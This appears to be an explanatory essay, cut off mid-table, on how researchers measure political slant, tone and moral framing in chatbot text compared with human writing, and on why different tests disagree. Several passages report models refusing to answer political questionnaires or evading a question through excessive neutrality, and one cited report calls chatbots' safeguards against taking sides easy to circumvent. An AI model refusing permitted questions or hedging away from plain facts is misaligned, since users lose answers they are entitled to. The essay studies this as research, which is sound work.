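# Political and moral slant in text by large language models, compared with human writing

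## What slant is and where in a model it could come from

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people use these chatbots to answer political questions, summarise the news, and draft articles and encyclopedias. Human writers do the same work, so researchers can compare the two kinds of text. They have found differences in tone, in the moral terms used (psychologists sort these into "moral foundations" such as care, loyalty and authority) and in which political side is presented more favourably.

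People disagree about how large these differences are, and even more about their cause, partly because of the vocabulary they use. "Bias" usually implies a fault that should be corrected. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose "stances" in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* partly to avoid that implication. Narrower terms make the disagreements easier to follow.

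### Stance, framing, tone and slant

Each rewrite below changes one thing in this invented news sentence: "The Senate voted on Tuesday to repeal the estate tax." The estate tax is the US federal tax on what a person leaves behind at death.

| What changes | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|
| Stance | "The Senate was right to vote on Tuesday to repeal the estate tax." |
| Framing | "Heirs to large fortunes will pay less after the Senate voted on Tuesday to repeal the estate tax." |
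| Tone | "In an ugly, chaotic session on Tuesday, the Senate voted to repeal the estate tax." |
| Slant | "The Senate voted on Tuesday to repeal the death tax." |

Stance is the position a text takes for or against a policy or claim. Tone is the emotion and judgement its wording conveys, and it need not match the stance. For example, a writer who calls a legislative session ugly may still be glad that it repealed a tax. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelled tweets for both and found that knowing whether a tweet's language was positive or negative helped predict its stance but was not enough on its own.

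Framing is the choice of which aspects of a matter to stress and in what terms. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account, which describes it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. The sentence about heirs and one about families who inherit farms may both be true. Entman's illustration is an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe programme's description read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it read "400 people will die", which is the same outcome.

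Slant is a systematic tendency of a body of text to favour one political or moral side, so a single sentence can only hint at it. One use of "death tax" in an article hints at slant because of who uses the phrase, but a newspaper that prefers it all year has a slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, counted phrases in the 2005 record of the US Congress and found that Republicans used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then scored 433 daily newspapers by whether their use of such phrases looked more like one party's speech or the other's.

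The four properties overlap in practice. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) follows a later definition of Entman's, in which slant depends on how framing favours one side, and "death tax" is also a frame. Researchers use different labels, too. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) uses "evaluative slant" for favouring a party through adjectives and verdicts, which is mostly tone, and defines selective coverage and framing separately. The distinctions still matter for measurement, because a test of one property can miss another. A model could decline to take any position on immigration and still describe it only as a security problem; *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) gives this as a reason to measure framing. Slant and tone can also move in different directions, according to the title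 of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026).

### Slanted compared with what?

Slant can only be measured against a reference point, and the text itself does not supply one. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) illustrates this with three reports of a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. Fox News opened its story by saying that US forces killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fending off ambushes. The New York Times put the number killed at "as many as 54" and reported that Iraqis disputed it and were angry. Al Jazeera's English site reported that commanders had no proof for the figure and that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians. The three reports covered the same events, and all of them could be accurate.

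Their definition is comparative. Roughly, outlet A leans to the right of outlet B if a reader who expects B's reporting habits, but unknowingly gets A's reports, would shift her beliefs to the right. This ranks outlets but doesn't generally identify a neutral point. The exception is when an outlet could simply report a fact but reports something else, because the truth then serves as the neutral point. When an outlet has to pick a few facts out of many, the definition doesn't make any choice neutral. Most of what chatbots write on politics seems to involve this kind of selection. A three-paragraph answer on gun control, for example, leaves out nearly everything one could write about it.

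So researchers bring in a reference from outside, usually one of four.

The general public is the most familiar point of comparison. Researchers ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with the population's, though they disagree about how to score the answers. The result depends on the country, since a model that matches public opinion in one may be well to the left of it in another. On questions of fact, the majority may also be wrong.

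Professional writers are a more natural comparison for news articles and encyclopedia entries, but they have slants too. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the political attitudes of a newspaper's potential readers account for about 20% of the variation in slant between papers, and the owner's identity accounts for far less. The result of comparing a model with newspapers will therefore depend on whether the papers come from conservative or liberal towns.

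The closest comparison for a model's text is the source it worked from, because the subject and facts stay the same. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with the original interviews and product reviews. The framing changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for most of the models and in 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small model. All of these models are now old. *CLEAR* (2025) examined arguments rewritten by Llama 3.1 and found a drift towards neutral wording, with average positivity falling from 13.18% to 11.39%. Percentage changes in these scores can mislead. Relative to its original, the median text became 14.59% less positive, but the mean change was an increase of 628.55%, probably because dividing by an original score close to zero gives a very large number. Comparison with the source also misses any slant the model carries over from it, so a faithful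 summary of a partisan article counts as having no slant.

Comparing a model's output with its whole training corpus, meaning all the text it learned from, shows whether the model has reproduced, softened or exaggerated the slant of that text. It does not show whether readers would find the output fair.

How slanted a model appears depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose the training corpus has three left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, the public is evenly split, and the model is summarising a neutral article. Suppose also that 60% of the politically loaded sentences the model writes lean left.

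| Reference (all figures invented) | Left-leaning share in the reference | The model's 60% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50% | 10 points further left |
| Source article, with neutral counted as an even balance | 50% | 10 points further left |
| Training corpus | 75% | 15 points further right |

The model is slanted to the left of the public and of its source, but it is less slanted than its corpus. One researcher could accurately report that AI text leans left, and another that training moderates a left-leaning internet, while agreeing on the slant of every sentence. If professional writers covering the same story also came out at 60%, a third researcher could report no slant. The comparison also sets a share of people and a share of documents against a share of sentences, as real studies do, although these units are not quite the same.

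The three-to-one ratio is invented but plausible. The six open training sets that Ceron and colleagues sampled had between 1.66 and 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

### How a chatbot is made and used

Chatbot training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, largely from the web, and has the model predict each next word, or more precisely each next fragment of a word, from the words before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but is not yet very good at answering questions. Slant can enter through what people have published, which sites the developer's crawler reaches, and which pages the filters remove. If one side's phrases are more common in the remaining text, the model becomes more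 likely to produce them, other things being equal. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a model whose developer publishes its training data, also lists a "midtraining" stage, in which the model continues to predict words but on text that the developer has filtered more strictly. The developer therefore chooses a second time which text to keep.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers. Ceron and colleagues list only 3 gigabytes of data for this stage of Olmo 3, compared with about 4 terabytes for pretraining, but these examples establish what an assistant's answer looks like. The writers' opinions could carry over to the model, as could the decision to include many examples on some political topics and none on others. If another model wrote the examples, its slant could pass to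 the new one.

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, describes the two main methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model, which scores answers as the raters would, and then tunes the chatbot towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. Both methods penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier state, so a lean acquired in pretraining can survive. New slant could come from the raters' politics or from the guidelines they follow. It could also arise indirectly. If raters reward gentle wording, and gentle wording is more common on one side of an issue, the model may drift to that side even if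 no rater preferred its policies. Fine-tuning and preference training together are called alignment tuning, or post-training.

The remaining influences change only the text the model receives, not its internal numbers. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, might call for balance on political topics or for a particular point of view. The user's wording also matters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that, averaged over nine models, questions worded in favour of one side moved answers 0.74 points towards it relative to a survey baseline, and questions worded against it moved them 0.23 points away. The study could not establish why the first shift was larger.

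Finally, many chatbots search the web and paste the pages they find into the model's input. Slant can enter through the search engine's ranking and through the pages themselves. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four families of models matched headlines that differed in framing, and the framing alone changed how misleading and how severe the models rated the news. Supplying the article body substantially reduced the effect on severity ratings. A chatbot that reads only headlines and search snippets is presumably more affected by framing than one that reads whole pages.

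### Finding the cause

Attribution means tracing a measured slant to one or more of these steps, which could be the pretraining text, the example answers, the raters' preferences, the instructions or the retrieved pages. Tam adds that a slant might emerge from the alignment process itself, without reflecting anyone's opinions in particular. Tam also notes that seeing a bias in the output does not reveal how it got there.

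Much of the evidence is correlational. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tested 43 models, found that neither size nor openness predicted political lean very well, and suggested that alignment strategy and institutional context matter more. This inference by elimination is fairly weak, because companies that align their models differently also train them on different text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that the region a model comes from affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it has to satisfy. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that government regulation of AI companies and the distinctive character of Chinese text could each explain differences in answers, and that decades of state censorship have helped to shape the text. Ceron and colleagues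 offer more direct evidence, comparing the positions in each training set with those of the model trained on it across eight policy issues. They found a very high average correlation of 0.88, but call it "associative rather than causal".

Researchers could better identify where slant comes from by changing one possible source, holding the others fixed and measuring again. Developers can do this easily with the system prompt. Anthropic (2026) ran its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model on 1,350 pairs of political requests, once with no added instructions and once with the system prompt of its claude.ai website, which includes instructions to be even-handed. The share of answers that acknowledged other viewpoints rose from 41.4% to 60.2%. The model was the same in both runs, so the system prompt is the obvious explanation.

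Comparing a base model with its tuned version helps isolate the effect of alignment tuning, since both share the same pretraining. Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asking the models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their maker's home region, but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.125).

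This is good evidence that tuning changed Qwen's answers, but the comparison treats all of post-training as one step, so it cannot separate the effect of the example answers from the effect of the raters. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model might have a preference that their test fails to bring out. If so, tuning would have exposed the lean rather than created it, and crediting either stage alone would be somewhat artificial.

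Researchers can test whether pretraining text causes slant by adding or removing documents and training the model again. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the sociologist Hannah Waight and colleagues describe adding Chinese state-coordinated news to the training of an open model, after which its answers became more favourable to the government. They needed the experiment because their comparison across countries was correlational, as they acknowledge in the abstract of *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

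Outsiders can rarely do any of this with the commercial models that most people use. They can reword a question, supply different pages and sometimes avoid the website's system prompt by using the access that companies sell to software developers. They cannot get the base model, the example conversations or the raters' choices, and they know little about what is in the corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on disclosure, found that they were least transparent about training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a fair example of what companies disclose. It gives the size of the text as more than 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) and lists broad sources such as web crawls, licensed datasets, user data, synthetic text and physical texts, but it does not describe the political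 make-up of any of them.

Open models help to varying degrees. Some developers release only the base and tuned versions, which allows a comparison like Bladon and Bent's. Of the three open models that Ceron and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3 came with both its post-training data and its intermediate versions. Even with all of these, most universities can't afford to repeat pretraining with a different mix of text, so researchers tend to train an existing model on additional documents. Waight and colleagues advise caution about their own result because recent training documents are more likely to influence a model. The same articles might have had a smaller effect if they had been scattered through the original corpus.

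## Chatbots' answers to political questions: why tests disagree

Tests of chatbots' political answers disagree widely. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, June 2026), Schaul reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. That October, a press release from Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), listed ChatGPT's model among the five. The two teams asked for different kinds of text and counted different things as slant.

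### Two tests with opposite headlines

Schaul asked six models 30 questions. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions to resemble what people ask chatbots about controversial issues. A system prompt limited every answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level (age 14 or 15). Schaul read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

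OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left's side in 24 of 30 answers, both sides in five and only the right's side in one. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative), 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory. OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

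Under this rule, an answer is slanted if it leaves one side out, which is much more likely with a 30-word limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, replicates the Post's test. Using the Post's prompt, its author got similar results for GPT-5.5 and a slightly lower figure, 38.0%, for Claude, then removed the constraints step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
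|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For the last row, the author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That removes the question about conquest, to which most Republicans would presumably also answer no. Under the Post's scoring, a model that argued only against conquest was marked left-only, even though both parties hold that view. Dropping such questions seems fair, but it makes the two parties' current voters the reference point for which disputes are mainstream.

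Parts of the system prompt other than the length limit also mattered. A sentence telling the models not to give "the essay" a title appeared to have more effect than the reading level, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side. This difference was within the margin of error, so the explanation is tentative.

GPT-5.5 is still not neutral. The author also had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers for whether they favoured one side, even if they mentioned both. By that standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, while 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's leaned left. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers failed to give right-leaning arguments substantive consideration. When it has room for a longer answer, GPT-5.5 apparently tends to present both sides and then favour one, which the Post's rule counts as balanced.

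In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the Swedish researchers Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked models for pieces of writing instead of answers. They took 97 policy proposals from three online voting guides, which match voters with parties, and added ten issues of their own. They combined each one with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions, and worded every request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version. This produced 24,717 requests per model, or 148,302 across six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades, which the researchers scored from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con". They left refusals out of the average.

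One of the proposals is that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. In the neutral version, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only pro, one mostly pro, 25 balanced, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and refused three times. Its position is therefore (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.459. The other five models averaged +0.827.

The researchers then calculated each model's average distance from each of the eight parties in parliament. The voting guides code a party's position on every proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, were closest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But the gaps between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, as to the Social Democrats.

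This measure is rather likely to place a model in the "middle". A model that wrote balanced text on everything would score 0 on every item. Since every party's position is one or two points from 0, that model would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, whatever the parties believed. All 48 published distances fall between 1.45 and 1.92.

The wording of the requests may skew the results in the same direction. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already sounds like a request to argue one side. With the neutral requests, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. If models go along with left-wing and right-wing proposals alike, their agreement with one bloc will tend to cancel out their agreement with the other. The researchers warn that the wording and selection of proposals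 could explain the lack of opposing texts. They also had not finished their planned check of the classifier by two human coders.

Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro. When limited to 30 words in English, it gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. When it could write a full text in Swedish, its answers were only slightly closer to the Social Democrats (1.45) than to the Moderates (1.60). Part of this difference may come from the country rather than the method. In a similar US study, every model leaned towards the Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is generally further left than the United States on taxes and welfare.

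### Letting readers decide

The Post took its questions and most of its system prompt from an earlier study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans score the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

The researchers showed raters pairs of answers and, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, asked which of the two was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction. They averaged the resulting 180,126 judgements to get a slant for each model. The published averages seem to fit a scale on which a judgement of Democratic slant counts as −1, Republican slant as +1 and no slant as 0. OpenAI's o3 model scored −0.17. On this scale, that score could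 come from 17 judgements of Democratic slant in every 100 and none of Republican slant, or from 45 Democratic and 28 Republican ones.

The average also depends on who is rating. Suppose Republicans rate a model −0.30 and Democrats rate it −0.04. With equal numbers of each, the model averages −0.17, even though the Democrats saw almost no slant. The researchers therefore also reported each party's ratings separately. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw one in the models of all eight companies. Democrats saw one in the models of seven, which makes it hard to attribute the result to conservative complaints alone.

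Raters perceived OpenAI's models as a group as furthest left, with a slant four times that of Google's. xAI's models were second, despite Elon Musk's promises of neutrality. Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Raters saw o3 as left-leaning on 27 of the 30 topics and neutral on three, whereas they saw Gemini 2.5 Pro as left-leaning on six, right-leaning on three and neutral on 21.

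The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in the essay *AI's Political Architecture* that raters now placed Grok furthest left and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models.

When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, raters found the answers less biased and better in quality, and trusted them more. According to Harrison, these answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A developer could presumably improve its model's score by adding such words, without changing much else.

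This method defines slant as whatever readers perceive as slanted. It would miss an omission that readers don't notice, and it could penalise an accurate answer on a subject where one party disputes the facts. Hall acknowledges this, and cites a Gemini answer from February 2024 as a warning about excessive neutrality. When asked whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, Gemini left the user to decide.

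### The companies' own tests

AI companies have less reason to publish unflattering results, but they can test far more answers than a newspaper can. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". One of the charged conservative prompts begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

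- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the prompt
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- declining a political question without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. Of the two older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Most answers to neutral prompts were close to objective. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had more effect than conservative ones.

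These scores don't show the direction of a model's slant. A model that flattered liberals could get the same score as one that flattered conservatives just as much. The test also leaves out web search, so it would miss any slant that comes from the pages ChatGPT retrieves.

OpenAI's best-known figure comes from a separate exercise, in which it applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes, cover letters and code. OpenAI does not give the share of responses that concern politics, though it says that politically slanted queries are rare. If one response in 100 is political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased, and if only one in 1,000 is, up to 10% could be. The estimate therefore implies that a typical ChatGPT user rarely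 sees political bias, but it is little help in judging how ChatGPT responds to political questions, such as those about abortion.

Anthropic tests whether a model helps both sides equally well. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced the 1,350 pairs of requests that the company later used to measure the effect of its system prompt. Each pair approaches one topic from opposite political sides, for instance by requesting a persuasive essay supporting a policy and another opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two responses together. If one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got bullet points, the pair scored low on even-handedness. The grader also recorded whether the responses acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

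| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic concedes that the comparison was not quite equal, because it ran its own models with the claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. More importantly, a model could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still take the left's side whenever someone asked it an open question. Most of the test would not detect this, although some of its requests ask for the model's opinion. Grok may be an example, since it did very well on this test but Hall's raters placed it furthest left at about the same time.

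Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A model may not recognise a bias it shares with the answers it is grading, and the public is unlikely to trust the result anyway. Anthropic did try other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one response merely observed that the issue was complex.

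High agreement between models shows that they apply a rule consistently, but not that people would apply the same one. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could produce more neutral text on request but could not assess bias as the study's respondents did. This seems a stronger objection than the conflict of interest, because it applies equally to universities that use language models as judges.

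### Counting partisan phrases

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, measured political slant without judges by adapting Gentzkow and Shapiro's comparison of newspapers with speeches in Congress.

The first step is to find phrases that one party uses much more than the other. Rozado took congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022, removed common words such as "and", and gave every remaining two-word phrase a score:

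χ² = (R·d − D·r)² / [(R + D)(R + r)(D + d)(r + d)]

R and D are the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and r and d are the number of times they used any other phrase. The formula gives higher scores to phrases that one party uses much more than the other. Suppose each party speaks 10,000 two-word phrases. Democrats say "gun violence" 80 times and Republicans 20 times, while Democrats say "health care" 120 times and Republicans 100 times. "Gun violence" then scores about 20 times as high as "health care", although both parties say "health care" more often.

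Rozado removed phrases that were rare in the New York Times, since few people outside Congress use them. He also removed the 100 most common phrases, such as city names. The final list contained the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases for each party.

The second step is to count those phrases in text written by a model. Here is an invented example with only four phrases.

| Phrase | Uses by Democrats | Uses by Republicans | Uses by the model |
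|---|---|---|---|
| gun violence | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| minimum wage | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| southern border | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| tax increases | 20 | 80 | 20 |

"Gun violence" makes up 30% of the model's partisan phrases, compared with 40% of the Democrats' and 10% of the Republicans'. To combine such differences across the whole list, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages two sets of proportions and measures how far each lies from the average. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. In the example, the divergence is about 0.035 between the model and the Democrats, and 0.125 between the model and the Republicans. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.09. A negative score means the model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'.

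The method works fairly well on news outlets. Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 outlets, and the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, an organisation that classifies outlets from left to right.

Rozado asked the models for policy recommendations on 27 topics and commentary on 290 public figures. All 20 chat models used language closer to that of Democrats. Six base models leaned the same way, but much less.

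Zero on this scale may not be neutral, however. Rozado also tested RightwingGPT, a model tuned on right-leaning text, and even it used Republican phrases only slightly more often than Democratic ones. One possible reason is that the Democrats' phrases, such as "health insurance", are more common in everyday English than the Republicans', such as "balanced budget". In that case, an apolitical writer would also look like a Democrat. Comparisons between models are probably safer, because all the models answered requests on the same topics. The method also can't distinguish using a phrase from quoting it to disagree.

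Rozado used three other methods on the same models. In the first, GPT-4o-mini classified the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and those of every chat model were mostly left-leaning. In the second, it rated the tone of their commentary on public figures, which tended to be warmer towards those on the left. In the third, the models answered three political questionnaires, and the chat models averaged left of centre on both economic and social questions. The base models were close to the centre on the questionnaires, possibly because they often answered incoherently, but leaned mildly left by every other method.

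Four methods that agree are more persuasive than one, but these four are not fully independent because two rely on GPT-4o-mini's labels. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that the models they tested often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. If GPT-4o-mini does the same, its labels would have exaggerated the lean of the policy recommendations.

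Rozado also averaged the four measures to rank the models. Google made both the least biased chat model, the small Gemma 1.1 2b, and the most biased, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer Gemini models have since scored as the most balanced in other tests, so it is risky to generalise about a company from one model or one year.

### Forced-choice tests

Researchers have criticised questionnaires more than any other method. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had used the test on language models. In ten of them, the researchers had pressed the models to choose.

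Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without pressing them to pick an option. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave one. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95% stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion and 63% argued both sides. The researchers also tried prompts that applied pressure, including one that told the model to pick an option "or I will lose my job". If a model would normally decline to choose, the side it picks under pressure is weak evidence about its ordinary answers.

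Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its position on the test's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On 23 of the 62 statements, it agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Still, both models tested this way landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every wording, though the test was bad at measuring how far left they were.

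The direction of the slant was less certain in some other early work. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* discusses a paper in which ChatGPT answered questions as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Its own answers matched those it gave as a Democrat. When Colin Fraser reversed the order in which the prompt mentioned the two parties, its own answers matched those it gave as a Republican most of the time.

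Researchers still use questionnaires, which are easy to run and allow comparison with older results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the Political Compass Test cannot capture open-ended reasoning, but defends it as consistent, citing an earlier finding by Rozado that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. This only partly answers the criticism, because those questionnaires also make models choose from fixed answers. Rozado's 2025 comparison is better evidence, since three of its methods used free text and showed chat models leaning in the same direction as they did on the questionnaires.

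Refusals also remain a problem. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, which reports political quizzes given to seven chatbots, describes most models' safeguards against taking sides as easy to circumvent, except those of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A quiz can't measure the slant of a model that won't answer, so it may reveal least about the models that are most careful to stay neutral.

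Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models on what people use them for, and making claims only about those uses. Röttger later led a team that derived writing tasks from real user requests, and the Swedish researchers took their 77 tasks from that set.

### One model and one answer under different rules

Tests disagree widely about Grok's political slant. Rozado ranked an early version as the second least biased of 20 chat models, whereas Hall's raters later placed Grok furthest left. In another audit, reported in News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, while Grok's mostly favoured the right.

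Some of this could be real change, because xAI has released several versions. But Grok 4.3 was given both the Post's test and the Swedish one in the summer of 2026. It gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones in the Post's test, yet was more conservative than the other five models on several Swedish proposals about migration, crime and gender. These results are compatible, because if a model leans left on some topics and right on others, its average will depend on the list of topics. The Swedish list includes 13 proposals on migration and citizenship and 11 on crime and justice. In the Post's test, too, Grok's position on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning, according to The Decoder.

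Scoring rules can disagree even about a single answer. Suppose someone asks whether the United States should admit more refugees, and a chatbot gives this invented reply:

> I think the United States should admit more refugees. Critics worry that this would encourage illegal immigrants to cross the southern border and would increase government spending, and those concerns are reasonable. But careful screening would address most of them, and many people's lives depend on it.

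| Scoring rule | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Balanced | The reply contains arguments from both sides |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Mostly pro (+1), so closer to parties that want more refugees | It favours one side but mentions objections |
| Rozado, phrase method | Closer to Republicans | It contains "illegal immigrants", "southern border" and "government spending", and no typically Democratic phrase |
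| OpenAI | Biased, with no direction given | The model presents a political opinion as its own |

The phrase method needs thousands of texts, so nobody would use it on three sentences. But the same thing could happen on a larger scale if a model regularly described conservative objections in conservatives' own words before rejecting them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters would probably see a Democratic slant, though their judgement might depend on which other answer they saw beside it. Anthropic's grader would also need the same chatbot's response to a request for the case against admitting more refugees.

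## Tone and moral language when models and people write the same piece

Most tests of chatbots' political answers compare them with those of parties, voters or other chatbots. News stories, summaries and essays allow a closer comparison because people have already written many of them. Researchers can have a model write its own version of a person's text, then compare the two for tone and moral language.

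### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, a person and a model write the same piece. The researcher first decides how much of the person's material to give the model. If a reporter has written about a factory closing, for example, the model could get only the headline, a summary of the facts, or the whole article with a request to shorten or rewrite it. The researcher then scores both texts in the same way, such as by counting angry words, and subtracts the reporter's score from the model's.

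Comparing articles that a model and a person wrote about the same event helps to separate the model's effect on tone from the subject's. Even a dry account of a factory closure will probably contain some sad words. If a model's articles were sadder than the average newspaper article, that might be because researchers had asked it to write about sad subjects. When both articles are about the same closure, the subject can't explain a difference in tone between them.

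The comparison is clearest when the model gets the full text, because any new wording or omission is then the model's. A model given only a headline has to invent facts, whereas the reporter gathered them. If it invents a retraining scheme for the workers, its article will be more cheerful than the reporter's because of that invention, rather than a preference for cheerful wording.

Comparing a model's article with a person's article on the same headline can't show whether pretraining or tuning produced a difference in tone. To find out, researchers would have to give the same headlines to the base and tuned versions of one model. The person's article isn't a neutral reference either. If the model's version is calmer than a reporter's angry article, it may have less of the reporter's slant, or it may understate how bad the events were.

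### News articles

For *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) collected 13,371 New York Times articles. The articles were published between October 2023 and January 2024, after the release of the six models tested, so no model could have memorised them. Each model got the headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph, and continued the text for up to 200 tokens. A separate program then labelled every paragraph with one of six emotions or as "neutral".

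| Label | Share of human paragraphs | Share of model paragraphs (lowest and highest of six models) |
|---|---|---|
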